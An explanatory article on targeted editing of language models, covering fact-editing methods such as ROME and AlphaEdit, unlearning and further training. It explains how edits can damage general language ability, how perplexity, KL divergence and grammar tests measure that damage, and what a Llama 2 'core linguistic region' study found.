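# Locating and protecting general language ability when a language model is edited

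## What it means to edit a model without harming its language

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train it once, at great expense, on a very large collection of documents. Afterwards they often want to change one thing about it, such as a fact that has gone out of date, a body of knowledge it should not have, or a language it handles badly. A targeted edit is a deliberate change to a trained model that aims to alter only one such thing. Because the same parts of the model serve many purposes, an edit can also damage its general language ability, meaning whatever it needs to produce and process well-formed text on any subject. In bad cases, the edited model produces gibberish. One remedy that several research groups have proposed is to find the parts that general language ability depends on and keep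 the edit away from them.

### Inside a language model

The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It uses these lists to compute, at every position in the text, the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition with a fixed set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and the edits discussed here change them. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is still used in editing experiments, has 1.5 billion weights. Many other models in this literature have six to eight billion.

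Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has two components. The first, attention, carries information between positions. In "The keys on the cabinet are", for example, it can carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. The second, the feed-forward layer, which many papers call a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It multiplies its input by one table of weights, passes the results through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies them by a second table. The numbers between the two multiplications are its neurons. Researchers also use the broader term "unit" for any single coordinate of the model's internal activity, and they call a unit's value on a given input its activation.

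A residual connection adds each component's input to its output, so the input to any component is the sum of what all the earlier ones produced (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*). This running sum is usually called the residual stream. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it is a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. A change to one layer enters the sum and so reaches every later layer, which is one reason small edits can have wide effects.

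### Three kinds of edit

The most studied kind rewrites a single fact. The motive is cost: as Sugawara and Okada (2026) note in *FedAlphaEdit*, the facts in a model go stale, and retraining the whole model to correct a few of them is not worth the money. A fact here is a triple of subject, relation and object, and the edit swaps the object. After it, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" might lead to "Rome". (Experimenters often insert false facts, since a model is unlikely to have learned those already.)

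The best-known method, ROME, dates from 2022 and treats a feed-forward layer as a memory. When a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, the first table of weights produces a pattern of neuron activations that works as a key, k. The second table, W, turns that key into a value that carries what the model has stored about the tower. ROME works out the value v that would make the model answer "Rome" and changes W so that k now leads to v. In the simplified form that Suresh and Hariharan (2026) give in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, the change is

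Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Adding Δ to the weights W makes the layer return exactly v for the edited key k, since (W + Δ)k = v. For any other key k′, the layer's output shifts by (v − Wk) times kᵀk′/(kᵀk), so the edit also changes the output for every input whose key overlaps with k, in proportion to the overlap. ROME's successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can write thousands of facts in one pass. The working versions of both methods use statistics about ordinary inputs to reduce these unintended shifts, but do not rule them out.

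Unlearning, by contrast, is meant to remove something from a model, such as the text of a copyrighted book or knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. The usual method trains the model on forget data, which shows what to remove, together with retain data, which shows what to keep.

Further training on new text is the least targeted of the three, since it can change every weight in the model. Developers use it to teach a model a new language or field. Its known drawback is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses old material as it learns the new. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model is as unsure as if it were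 choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They deleted the 1% of weights that mattered least in Llama 2 7B, which did almost no harm, and then trained the model on 200,000 samples of Chinese. Perplexity improved from 6.5 to 5.6 on Chinese text but rose from 14 to 488 on English text.

### What goes wrong

Researchers at first judged a factual edit by whether the model gave the new answer, still gave it when the question was reworded, and kept its answers to unrelated questions the same. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested more broadly. They applied four editing methods to three models and ran each edited model on eight tasks unrelated to the edits, including mathematical word problems, summarization, dialogue and sentiment analysis. Scores fell as edits accumulated. The worst result came from KN, a method that finds and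 modifies individual neurons that contribute to a fact. A single KN edit changed fewer than 1% of the weights but reduced LLaMA-1 7B's scores to nearly zero on every task.

Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to the weights changing too much, and they measured the change for ROME on GPT-2 XL. After one edit, 20% of the entries in the edited weight matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value. After fifteen edits, 73% had.

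The finding has held up on newer models and methods. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They tested it on MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions across many subjects). AlphaEdit, in the lower rows, is a 2025 method that restricts each edit in order to preserve existing knowledge.

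| Method | Edits | MATH-500 (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.2 | 46.1 |
| ROME | 10 | 82.2 | 43.3 |
| ROME | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 10 | 85.2 | 45.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 81.4 | 45.8 |

The model lost little ability after ten ROME edits, but after a hundred its MMLU-Pro score was zero. Blind guessing on multiple-choice questions scores above zero, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers at all, which points to a failure of language or basic function and not only of reasoning. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports a similar result on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using edits that insert passages of text instead of triples. After 100 edits with either of two methods, the model scored near zero on three language tasks, including CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. One of these methods was RECT, the remedy Gu and colleagues had proposed,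 which discards the smaller relative changes in each edit.

Some of the evidence that editing harms a model's language is weaker than it looks. In the case that drew the most attention, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to insert into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. That one edit left the model unable to write coherent text. But *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traced such single-edit collapses mainly to a fault in ROME's code, which did not use the same key throughout the formula and so produced an enormous change for certain facts. With consistent keys, the highest perplexity among the collapse cases in one model dropped from about 26,000 to 71, about the same as after a normal edit.

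Editing does not always do much harm to general ability. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied a version of MEMIT to two models that fill in blanked-out tokens instead of generating text from left to right. The average over six general tasks stayed within 0.5 percentage points of the unedited score for one model and within 1.8 points for the other. The damage from editing therefore depends on the method, the number of edits and the kind of model. The faulty ROME code cannot explain all of the damage, because MEND, which trains a second network to propose the weight changes and does not use ROME's formula, reduced the DeepSeek model's score to zero within ten edits in tests by Ren and colleagues.

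### The proposal

AlphaEdit's rows in the table suggest that the way an edit moves through the weights matters a good deal. The proposal to protect general language ability builds on that thought, and it is a chain of three claims:

1. General language ability depends on a small part of the model.
2. Researchers can find that part.
3. An edit that stays out of it still works.

Locating and protecting language ability can fail in three ways. If the ability is spread evenly through the weights, the only complete protection is to change nothing. If it is concentrated but the search finds only part of it, an edit can still damage the rest. And if a fact is stored in the same weights as grammar, protecting those weights blocks the edit.

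The idea has no single originator, and groups with different aims have arrived at different versions of it. The versions differ in their protected set, the things an edit is either forbidden to change or penalized for changing.

The set can consist of individual weights. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues searched Llama 2 for a "core linguistic region" of about 1% of its weights and found that freezing the most important weights during further training slowed the loss of other languages. Freezing is simple because the training procedure computes its updates as usual and skips the frozen weights.

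The part of the model to protect can be a set of units. Some researchers look for units that respond more strongly to language than to other input, because they think these units support language ability. To protect a unit, an editor must not change the weights that determine its value.

It can also consist of directions. A direction is a particular mixture of many units, some of them in negative amounts, and it need not line up with any single unit or weight. An editor who protects a direction may still change every weight in a table, provided that the changes cancel out along that direction. In the formula above, this means choosing Δ so that Δk′ is zero for every key k′ worth keeping. AlphaEdit does this by projecting each edit onto the null space of a stored sample of keys, which is the set of directions on which the sample has no component. The sample is finite, and Sugawara and Okada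 point out that the projection is only approximate in practice. Suresh and Hariharan found that its protection weakened after about 5,000 edits.

A second way to choose directions uses the weights instead of stored inputs. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that general abilities are concentrated in the directions that a weight table amplifies most. Their method, REVIVE, takes an edit computed by another method and filters out whatever would affect those directions. REVIVE therefore depends on all three claims. AlphaEdit relies on fewer assumptions, because it can protect whatever the sample covers without any theory of where language ability sits, as long as the sample leaves some directions free.

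An editing method can also protect weights to different degrees. *FisherEdit* (2026) allows any weight to change but penalizes each change, more heavily for weights to which the model's predictions are more sensitive. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 10.8 after 200 edits and 11.1 after 1,000, a smaller rise than under AlphaEdit or RECT.

### Ablation and the comparison with the brain

Researchers test whether language ability depends on some part of a model by disabling that part and seeing what fails, a method called ablation. Neurologists reason similarly when they infer a brain region's function from the abilities patients lose when it is damaged, but researchers can choose which part of a model to disable and restore it afterwards.

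An experimenter can disable part of a model in several ways, and the simplest is to set it to zero. Hanna and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result, because activations and weights are seldom zero when a model runs normally. If performance drops, the part may have been important, or the zero may have pushed the model into a state that never normally arises and disrupted everything downstream. Replacing an activation with its average over many inputs is gentler, but the average can also be a value that the model never produces. A third method, activation patching, copies in the value that the same part takes on a different input, so the replacement is one the model does produce. To test where a model represents that a subject is plural, the experimenter can run it on "The keys on the cabinet", replace one component's activation with the one from "The key on the cabinet",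 and check whether the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are". Hanna and colleagues know of no equivalent of patching for weights, so claims about protected weights mostly rest on the cruder tests.

Even a clean ablation shows only that a part is necessary, not that it is sufficient by itself. It also doesn't show whether the search has found everything that matters, which an editor needs to know to protect language ability.

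Brain research has also supplied a hypothesis and a method. Evelina Fedorenko and other neuroscientists describe a language network in the human brain, a set of regions that respond to both spoken and written language. The regions are in much the same places across languages, and they respond little to mathematics, music or reasoning about other people's thoughts. To find the network, experimenters scan people while they read well-formed sentences and again while they read lists of non-words, then select the regions that respond differently to the two. Researchers use almost the same contrast to search for language units in models. The network has also inspired a distinction between formal competence, getting the form of language right, and functional competence, using language to reason or recall facts. Some neuroscientists dispute this account. Murphy and Woolnough object that it relies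 too heavily on brain scans, and Forkel and Hagoort doubt that formal and functional language use can be separated. Hanna and colleagues take no position on the brain and study the question only in language models.

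## Choosing what to protect and testing for damage

To find and protect the parts of a model that support general language ability, researchers must first decide what that ability includes. Studies differ on this, often without discussing it. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), a search for neurons whose loss cripples a model, uses perplexity as its main measure. Zhang and colleagues, who developed REVIVE, use four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. One tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, and the others test whether it can tell how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. An edited model could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, so readers need to know how a study measured general ability to judge a claim that it was preserved.

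### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, propose separating formal from functional competence, the distinction introduced earlier. Formal competence includes knowing which strings could be words ("blick" could be an English word, "bnick" could not), how parts of words combine, which words fit which slots in a sentence, and how words combine into sentences. It covers oddities as well as rules. For instance, English does not allow "a days" but does allow "a beautiful five days in New York". Functional competence draws on abilities that are not specific to language. Mahowald and colleagues discuss four: formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds, and social reasoning.

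Part of Mahowald and colleagues' evidence that language and thought are separate in humans comes from people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language but can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. They warn against inferring good thinking from good language, or bad language from bad thinking. Both mistakes are easy to make with an edited model, which may still write well after losing many other abilities, or fail at arithmetic with its language intact.

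A factual edit is supposed to change world knowledge, which is part of functional competence, so protecting all of functional competence would prevent the edit. Protecting only formal competence allows it, but the edit might then ruin an unprotected ability such as arithmetic, so functional abilities other than the target still need testing.

Word meaning is the hardest case to classify as formal or functional. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and how those meanings combine, as formal. They count general conceptual knowledge, which people also use to understand pictures, as functional. But it is not obvious whether knowing that a dirge is a mournful song is knowledge of a word or knowledge about music.

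The choice of what to protect can decide whether an edited model passes a test for damage. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, studied quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights in fewer bits. They asked 27 compressed models to write sentences containing each of 429 rare English words and to define each word in one sentence. Granite 4.0 H 1B, a model with about a billion weights, used the word in 91% of its sentences at full precision and in 89% after compression to roughly 2.6 bits per weight. The share of words it defined correctly fell from 84% to 48%. It no longer recognized "dirge" as an English word, but it still wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". The syntax of that sentence is faultless, so a test of language ability that left out word meaning would detect almost no damage.

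Writing a sentence was the easier of the two tasks, because the prompt supplied the word and the model only had to copy it in. Quantization also changes nearly every weight, so targeted edits may not cause a loss of the same size. Even so, the result shows that a model can lose a word's meaning and still use the word in a well-formed sentence.

Whole constructions raise the same difficulty. Models handle the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax is better, they can fail to conclude that the semantics is better too. Mahowald and colleagues treat this as formal success and functional failure, but one could also argue that a speaker who cannot draw that conclusion has not fully learned the construction.

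### Perplexity

Perplexity is the usual first test because it needs no questions or answer key, only text. For a text of T tokens to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_T, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386, which average 1.040, and the exponential of 1.040 is 2.83. The product of the probabilities is 1/64, and the fourth root of 64 is also 2.83.

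Perplexity works well for detecting collapse. Yang and colleagues edited three models to produce versions of each at 23 levels of perplexity, and found that perplexity correlated significantly with scores on other tasks. Singh and colleagues measured compressed models, and in the worst of these, perplexity rose from 9 to 21,797 and the output was strings of digits and fragments of mixed scripts.

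Smaller damage is harder to detect, because perplexity is an average. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0214 also give 2.83, although the model now finds the last token more than ten times less likely than before. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) illustrates the problem by adding random noise to a model's log-probabilities. If the noise is symmetric, perplexity stays the same on average, but the generated text gets worse as the noise grows. (Whether compression behaves like random noise is uncertain, as the paper concedes.)

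The same averaging can hide the loss of a rare construction. If one token in 10,000 depends on the construction, and an edit cuts the probability of each such token from 0.1 to 0.000001, the model has in effect lost it. The edit adds 11.5 to the negative logarithm for each of these tokens, but the average over all tokens rises by only 0.00115, and a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.01. Some constructions are far rarer. Mahowald and colleagues describe one, as in "Surprising though I know it may be", that occurs 58 times in a corpus of 7 billion sentences, so a test text of ten million sentences would probably contain no examples.

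Rare items may also be the most at risk. In all eight models with fewer than two billion weights that Singh and colleagues tested, compression destroyed more definitions of rare words than of common ones. However, they cite an experiment on larger models in which accuracy fell more on questions about well-known people and things than on questions about obscure ones, so the pattern is not general.

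Facts can disappear in the same way, because few tokens state them. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) found that perplexity hardly changed at compression levels up to 45–60%, but compressed versions of the chatbot Vicuna 7B gave false or irrelevant answers to a question that the original had answered correctly. Singh and colleagues compared two compressed models whose perplexity rose by similar amounts, 47.6% and 44.7%. Correct definitions fell by 43.6% in the first model but by only 3.6% in the second. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), which tested compressed models on financial tasks, found that ranking the compression methods by perplexity gave the correct order for classification but not for questions about numbers.

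*Accuracy is Not All You Need* recommends reporting Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as well. At each position in a text, it compares the probabilities p(x) that the original model gives to every possible next token with the probabilities q(x) from the changed model:

KL = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

The result is never negative and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, so changes at different positions cannot cancel out. On text unrelated to the edit, it directly measures leakage, which is the change an edit causes in outputs it was not meant to affect. It does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so it cannot replace tests of particular abilities.

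### Minimal pairs and acceptability

Linguists test grammar with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one small respect, only one of them grammatical. The standard English collection, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". A model scores a point if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and humans score 89%.

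In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran BLiMP on six unedited models with one to nine billion weights. All six scored between 75% and 80% overall, but their scores differed widely between categories. They scored at least 98% on reflexives such as "themselves" but only 64% to 72% on the rules about where in a sentence a question word can originate. If an edit reduced one of BLiMP's twelve categories from 99% to chance, the average across categories would fall by only about four points, so scores need to be reported by category.

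Minimal pairs miss two kinds of damage. The score depends only on which sentence of a pair is more probable, so if an edit made every sentence a million times less probable, the BLiMP score would stay the same, though perplexity would rise sharply. Minimal pairs also don't test whether a model's facts are right. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is grammatical, and a model could lose every fact it had learned and still give "themselves" a higher probability than "itself" where the grammar requires it. Minimal pairs can, however, test rare constructions, because an editor can write pairs for a phrase like "a beautiful five days" without waiting for it to appear in a test text.

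CoLA, the grammar task within GLUE, tests acceptability judgements about single sentences. It has 10,657 sentences, labelled acceptable ("The book was written by John") or unacceptable ("Books were sent to each other by the students"). A model that always answered "acceptable" would be right about 70% of the time. Researchers usually run the test by asking the model whether a sentence is acceptable, which also tests whether it can follow the question. A model that no longer answers questions will fail CoLA even if its grammar is fine. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that direct questions underestimate what models have learned about grammar.

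The alternative is to use the probability of the sentence, but Wang and colleagues show that this works poorly when sentences aren't compared in matched pairs. After correcting the probabilities for sentence length, they calculated how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where 0.5 is chance. The results were 0.58 to 0.62 on BLiMP's sentences taken individually, roughly 0.63 to 0.69 on CoLA, and close to 0.5 on SyntaxGym.

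Probability is a usable test of grammar for comparing the sentences in a pair, but a bad one for comparing unrelated sentences. It measures how likely people are to write a sentence, and people make mistakes. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is a common kind of slip, and is probably likelier than a long, correct sentence about a key too rusted to fit its keyhole. Probability also reflects plausibility. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to detect grammaticality from the model's internal activity. The classifier was better than probability at judging grammar, and some versions needed only a few neurons, but probability was better at separating sensible sentences ("The actor won the award") from odd ones ("The actor won the battle"). If an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the probability of many sentences about the tower should change, and those changes would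 not be evidence about the model's grammar.

### Knowledge tests and generated text

MMLU, the best-known test of knowledge, and MMLU-Pro both consist of multiple-choice questions. A low score after an edit can mean the model has lost facts, reasoning or the ability to answer questions at all. Because the model only has to pick an option, a high score doesn't show that it can still write.

*Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) used ROME to edit models at different layers, then tested the edited models on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice set. It also used Vicuna 7B to measure the perplexity of the first 20 tokens of each answer the edited models produced. Edits to layers 25 and 30 severely damaged the models' language by this measure, but CommonsenseQA scores stayed very high. The perplexity measure needed a penalty for repetition because some edited models repeated the same tokens over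 and over, which lowered their perplexity.

That problem affects every use of perplexity on text the edited model has written. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a separate model to compute the perplexity of several generated passages. A passage made of repetitions and one in very simple language had the lowest perplexity, while a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unexpected place had the highest. Perplexity on text written by people is a safer test for damage, because the edited model cannot lower its score by writing predictable text.

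Many editing papers instead report a fluency score that measures how varied the two- and three-word sequences in the output are. *In-Context Editing* (2024) found that this score can fail to penalize meaningless sentences and repetition. It proposes also reporting the perplexity of the text that follows the edited answer, divided by the perplexity of the prompt and answer together. A newly inserted fact is surprising in itself, so without the division a successful edit could look like damaged language.

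None of these scores replaces reading some of the output. In *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), one model that had unlearned facts about an invented author answered a question about him in French by repeating a garbled version of his name. A test that checks only whether the correct answer is gone would count this as a success.

### Why one language is not enough

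Farashah and colleagues also give the best reason to test several languages. They trained Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, on questions and answers about invented authors in ten languages. They then made it unlearn two of the authors in one language at a time and measured perplexity on 500 ordinary sentences in each of the ten languages.

In six cases out of ten, the language of the unlearning suffered the largest rise. In the other four, a different language did:

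| Language of unlearning | Average rise in perplexity | Worst-affected language | Rise in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | Indonesian | 0.71 |
| French | 1.02 | Indonesian | 1.33 |
| Hindi | 1.25 | Farsi | 1.56 |
| Korean | 0.88 | Japanese | 1.09 |

Testing only English after unlearning in English would have missed the worst of the damage. The differences are small, and the ranking is approximate because the rises are in points rather than percentages and languages start from different perplexities. The pattern also changed when Farashah and colleagues removed national stereotypes instead of authors. Perplexity then rose markedly on Japanese text, regardless of the language used for unlearning. The most vulnerable language may depend on what the edit removes, and an editor cannot identify it in advance.

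The success of the edit also needs testing in several languages. One unlearning method, applied in English, reduced the model's probability for the answers it was meant to forget from 0.98 to nearly zero in English, but only to 0.86 in Hindi.

### A test protocol

These measures can show that a protected edit did little damage, but not that the choice of protected set was the reason. Showing that takes matched controls, which are comparison runs that differ from the protected run in only one respect. A convincing test needs the following.

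1. A baseline. The experimenter runs every test on the unedited model and again after the same edit without protection. Otherwise an old weakness can pass for new damage, since 78% on BLiMP is normal for an unedited model. The unprotected run guards against crediting protection with preventing harm that would not have occurred anyway. Ten ROME edits barely hurt the DeepSeek model discussed earlier, so a protected run of ten edits that also did little harm would prove nothing. It helps to compare results item by item. When Singh and colleagues did so for the Granite model, they found 179 words whose definitions had become wrong and 21 whose definitions had become right, and a total shows only the difference.

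2. Held-out text that the search for the protected set did not use. Without it, an experimenter may conclude that the set protects language when it protects only the sample. AlphaEdit shows how easily this could happen. In theory its projection leaves the layer's output unchanged for every stored key, so a test on the text that supplied the keys would look good however much damage the edit did elsewhere. The new text should cover other subjects and other languages.

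3. A random protected set of equal size. Any restriction limits what an edit can do, so protecting almost anything might reduce the damage. If random sets work as well as the chosen one, the search has found nothing special about language. The random sets should come from the same layers, since protecting layers that the edit never touches would restrict nothing, and the experimenter should draw several. Wang and colleagues averaged over 30 when they compared their chosen neurons with random ones. The experiment on freezing Llama 2's most important weights, described earlier, lacks this control.

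4. A run matched for edit success. The surest way to preserve a model is not to edit it, and a protected set that blocks the edit will look excellent on every test of language. Farashah and colleagues' results show the trap. An unlearning method called GradDiff reduced the probability of the forgotten answers in English to practically zero, but the probability of the answers the model was meant to keep fell from 0.98 to 0.74. A gentler method, NPO, left the retained answers at 0.96 but the forgotten ones at 0.25, well above the 0.09 of a model that had never seen them. NPO may well be the better method, as Farashah and colleagues believe, but these figures cannot settle it because NPO also forgot less. A fair comparison adjusts the strength of both methods until they forget equally well and only then measures the damage.

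5. A run matched for size of change. A protected edit often changes the weights less than an unprotected one, and the smaller change might account for all of the benefit. To rule this out, the experimenter shrinks the unprotected edit until both changes are equally large, measured for instance by the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues applied the same principle to random disturbances of Llama 3 8B. Disturbances along the directions that a weight table amplifies most sharply reduced the GLUE scores, while equally large ones along the weakest directions had little effect, so size alone could not explain the difference. This run cannot double as the one matched for edit success, because an edit that has to avoid the protected set may need a larger change to work equally well.

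6. Repeated edits. A method that looks safe after one edit, or after several hundred, may only be postponing the damage. Zhang and colleagues applied 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B in 20 rounds of 100, testing after each round. General ability stayed stable in the early rounds, deteriorated rapidly after the tenth and had almost entirely collapsed by the twentieth. An experimenter who stopped after 500 edits would have called the method safe.

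## Locating the weights that language depends on

The most direct way to find the weights that language depends on is to delete one, measure the damage, put it back and move on to the next. The usual measure of damage is the loss, which is the average negative log-probability whose exponential is perplexity. If L(θ) is the loss of a model with weights θ on some text, the importance of weight j is the amount by which the loss changes when that weight becomes zero:

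Iⱼ = |L(θ) − L(θ with θⱼ = 0)|

For Llama 2 7B, this would take about seven billion runs through the text, so researchers estimate the result instead. They use the gradient gⱼ, which is the rate at which the loss changes as weight j changes. Over a short enough distance the loss behaves like a straight line with slope gⱼ. Setting the weight to zero moves it by −θⱼ, so the loss should change by about −gⱼθⱼ, which gives

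Iⱼ ≈ |gⱼθⱼ|

The estimate takes little compute because a standard algorithm, backpropagation, computes the gradients of all the weights together in about the time of a few ordinary runs. But it is only the first term of a series. The next term is ½hⱼθⱼ², where hⱼ is the curvature, or the rate at which the gradient changes.

A model with a single weight θ illustrates the effect the missing term can have. Suppose its loss is ½(θ − 2)². The loss is lowest at θ = 2, and deleting the weight, which sets it to 0, brings the loss to 2 whatever the weight's current value.

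| Weight θ | Current loss | Gradient | Estimated importance | True cost of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.805 | −1.9 | 0.19 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The estimate is good for a small weight but useless for a perfectly trained one, because training moves every weight towards the point where its average gradient is zero. In a fully trained model, the score would be close to zero for every weight, however important it was.

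Researchers partly avoid the problem by scoring many batches of text separately and adding up the scores. Suppose there are two batches, with losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 3)². Their average is lowest at θ = 2, where the two gradients are +1 and −1. Averaging the gradients first makes them cancel, so the score is zero again. Taking the absolute value of θ times the gradient for each batch before averaging gives a score of 2, which in this example happens to equal the true increase in average loss when the weight is deleted.

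But this agreement is a coincidence. If the losses on the two batches were lowest at 1.9 and 2.1, the gradients would be +0.1 and −0.1 and the average score would be 0.2, although deleting the weight would still raise the loss by 2. The summed score depends on how strongly different texts pull a weight in different directions. A weight already at the best value for every text would score zero, and some of the weights behind general language ability might be like that.

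The score also estimates how much deleting a weight would raise the loss, while most edits change the weight only slightly. In the single-weight model, moving the weight from 2 to 2.1 raises the loss by only 0.005. A high score is therefore indirect evidence that an edit should leave a weight alone.

### Removing the core linguistic region

Zhang and colleagues (the group that searched for a core linguistic region, not the group behind REVIVE) used this score on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Their earlier preprint, *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), describes the oddity that first interested them. After a little training on Chinese instructions, a Llama model sometimes switched to English, Japanese or Russian in the middle of a Chinese answer, but the meaning continued across the switch. They guessed that some part of the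 model handled patterns common to all these languages.

To find the region that language depends on, the researchers continued training Llama 2 on Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese, using 100,000 samples per language, and added up each weight's scores across the six languages. They then set the highest-scoring weights to zero and measured perplexity on separate text in 30 languages. They did not change the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. The region's spread through all the layers is not a finding, because they took the same percentage of weights from every table.

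These are the results for the 7B model on Arabic, where its perplexity was 6.8 before any removal:

| Share of weights zeroed | Highest-scoring | Random | Lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67,579,496 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 3% | 127,208 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| 5% | 112,505 | 10.8 | 6.8 |

Removing the top 3% of weights destroyed the 7B model's ability in all 30 languages tested, including the 24 that had played no part in choosing the weights. Perplexity ranged from 16,573 on English to 381,071 on Tamil. The 13B model was also badly damaged, with a perplexity of 102,255 on Arabic, compared with 7.1 after removing random weights. Choosing the weights from 10,000 samples per language instead of 100,000 made little difference. Some of the test texts were very short (the Swahili one had 630 tokens), but the effect is so large that this hardly matters.

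Perplexities this high, though, probably reflect how badly the computation has gone wrong rather than how much language the model has lost. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. A perplexity of 67 million means that the damaged model gives the correct tokens far less probability than uniform guessing would. Removing 1% of the weights also produced a much higher perplexity than removing 5%, which makes no sense if perplexity measures lost language ability.

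### Retraining after removal

A second experiment gives more direct evidence about what the region contains. Zhang and colleagues set the top 1% of weights in the 7B model to zero, then trained the damaged model on Chinese text. In one run they kept those weights frozen at zero and trained only the rest, and in another they trained all the weights.

| Chinese training samples | Chinese perplexity, frozen at zero | Chinese perplexity, free to change | English perplexity, frozen at zero | English perplexity, free to change |
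|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 254,772,480 | 254,772,480 | 4,244,070 | 4,244,070 |
| 2,000 | 674 | 6.1 | 158,431 | 14.4 |
| 20,000 | 20.7 | 6.6 | 32,506 | 19.0 |
| 200,000 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5,302 | 449 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the region encodes linguistic competence across languages. When its weights are frozen, the model has to relearn the rules of language elsewhere, and those rules are biased towards Chinese because the model is trained only on Chinese. If the weights are free to change, the model can rebuild its competence in place, and its English recovers along with its Chinese.

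But the speed of the recovery suggests something else. After 2,000 samples of Chinese, English perplexity was back to 14.4, and it had been about 14 in a model missing only its least important weights. Two thousand Chinese samples cannot have taught a model English. Nearly everything it needed for English must still have been in the other 99% of the weights, out of use until the zeroed weights took on workable values again. On this reading the region is more like a fuse box than a library. (The later rise to 449 is catastrophic forgetting, and is close to the rise to 488 described earlier.)

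If most of what a model has learned about English lies outside the region, protecting the region might not be enough, because an edit elsewhere could still destroy some of that knowledge. The frozen run also shows that Chinese does not strictly need these weights, since the rest of the model learned to do without them.

### Why the region seemed to move

In the 2023 preprint, the same researchers had located the core region using what looks like the opposite rule. They trained Llama 2 on each of the six languages and looked for the weights that changed least relative to their original values. Just under 1% of the weights changed by no more than 3% in all six languages, while 16% changed by at least 5% in all six. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that languages share basic rules, so the weights that hold those rules should not need to change when the model is trained on a new language.

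The tests appeared to support this. Disturbing the 1% of weights that had changed least raised the 7B model's perplexity on Chinese text to 71,138, while disturbing the 1% that had changed most left it at 6.8, the same as for random weights. The core is therefore called the "Bottom" region in the preprint and the "Top" region in the 2024 paper.

Both rules favour large weights, so they are less opposed than they sound. The preprint's rule picks the weights that changed least relative to their size, and the 2024 rule picks those with the largest product of gradient and weight. Suppose that training moves two weights, 0.5 and 0.01, by 0.001 each, and that both have a gradient of 0.1. The larger weight has changed by 0.2% and the smaller by 10%, so the preprint's rule picks the larger one. Their scores under the 2024 rule are 0.05 and 0.001, so it also picks the larger one. Equal movement is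 a plausible assumption, because the training algorithms commonly used for language models rescale their updates so that most weights move by similar amounts.

So the two regions probably overlap heavily, although the overlap would need to be measured. The preprint's retraining experiment also suggests this. When Zhao and colleagues disturbed the least-changed 1% and then let it change during retraining, 2,000 Chinese samples brought English perplexity back down from 31,760 to 13.9.

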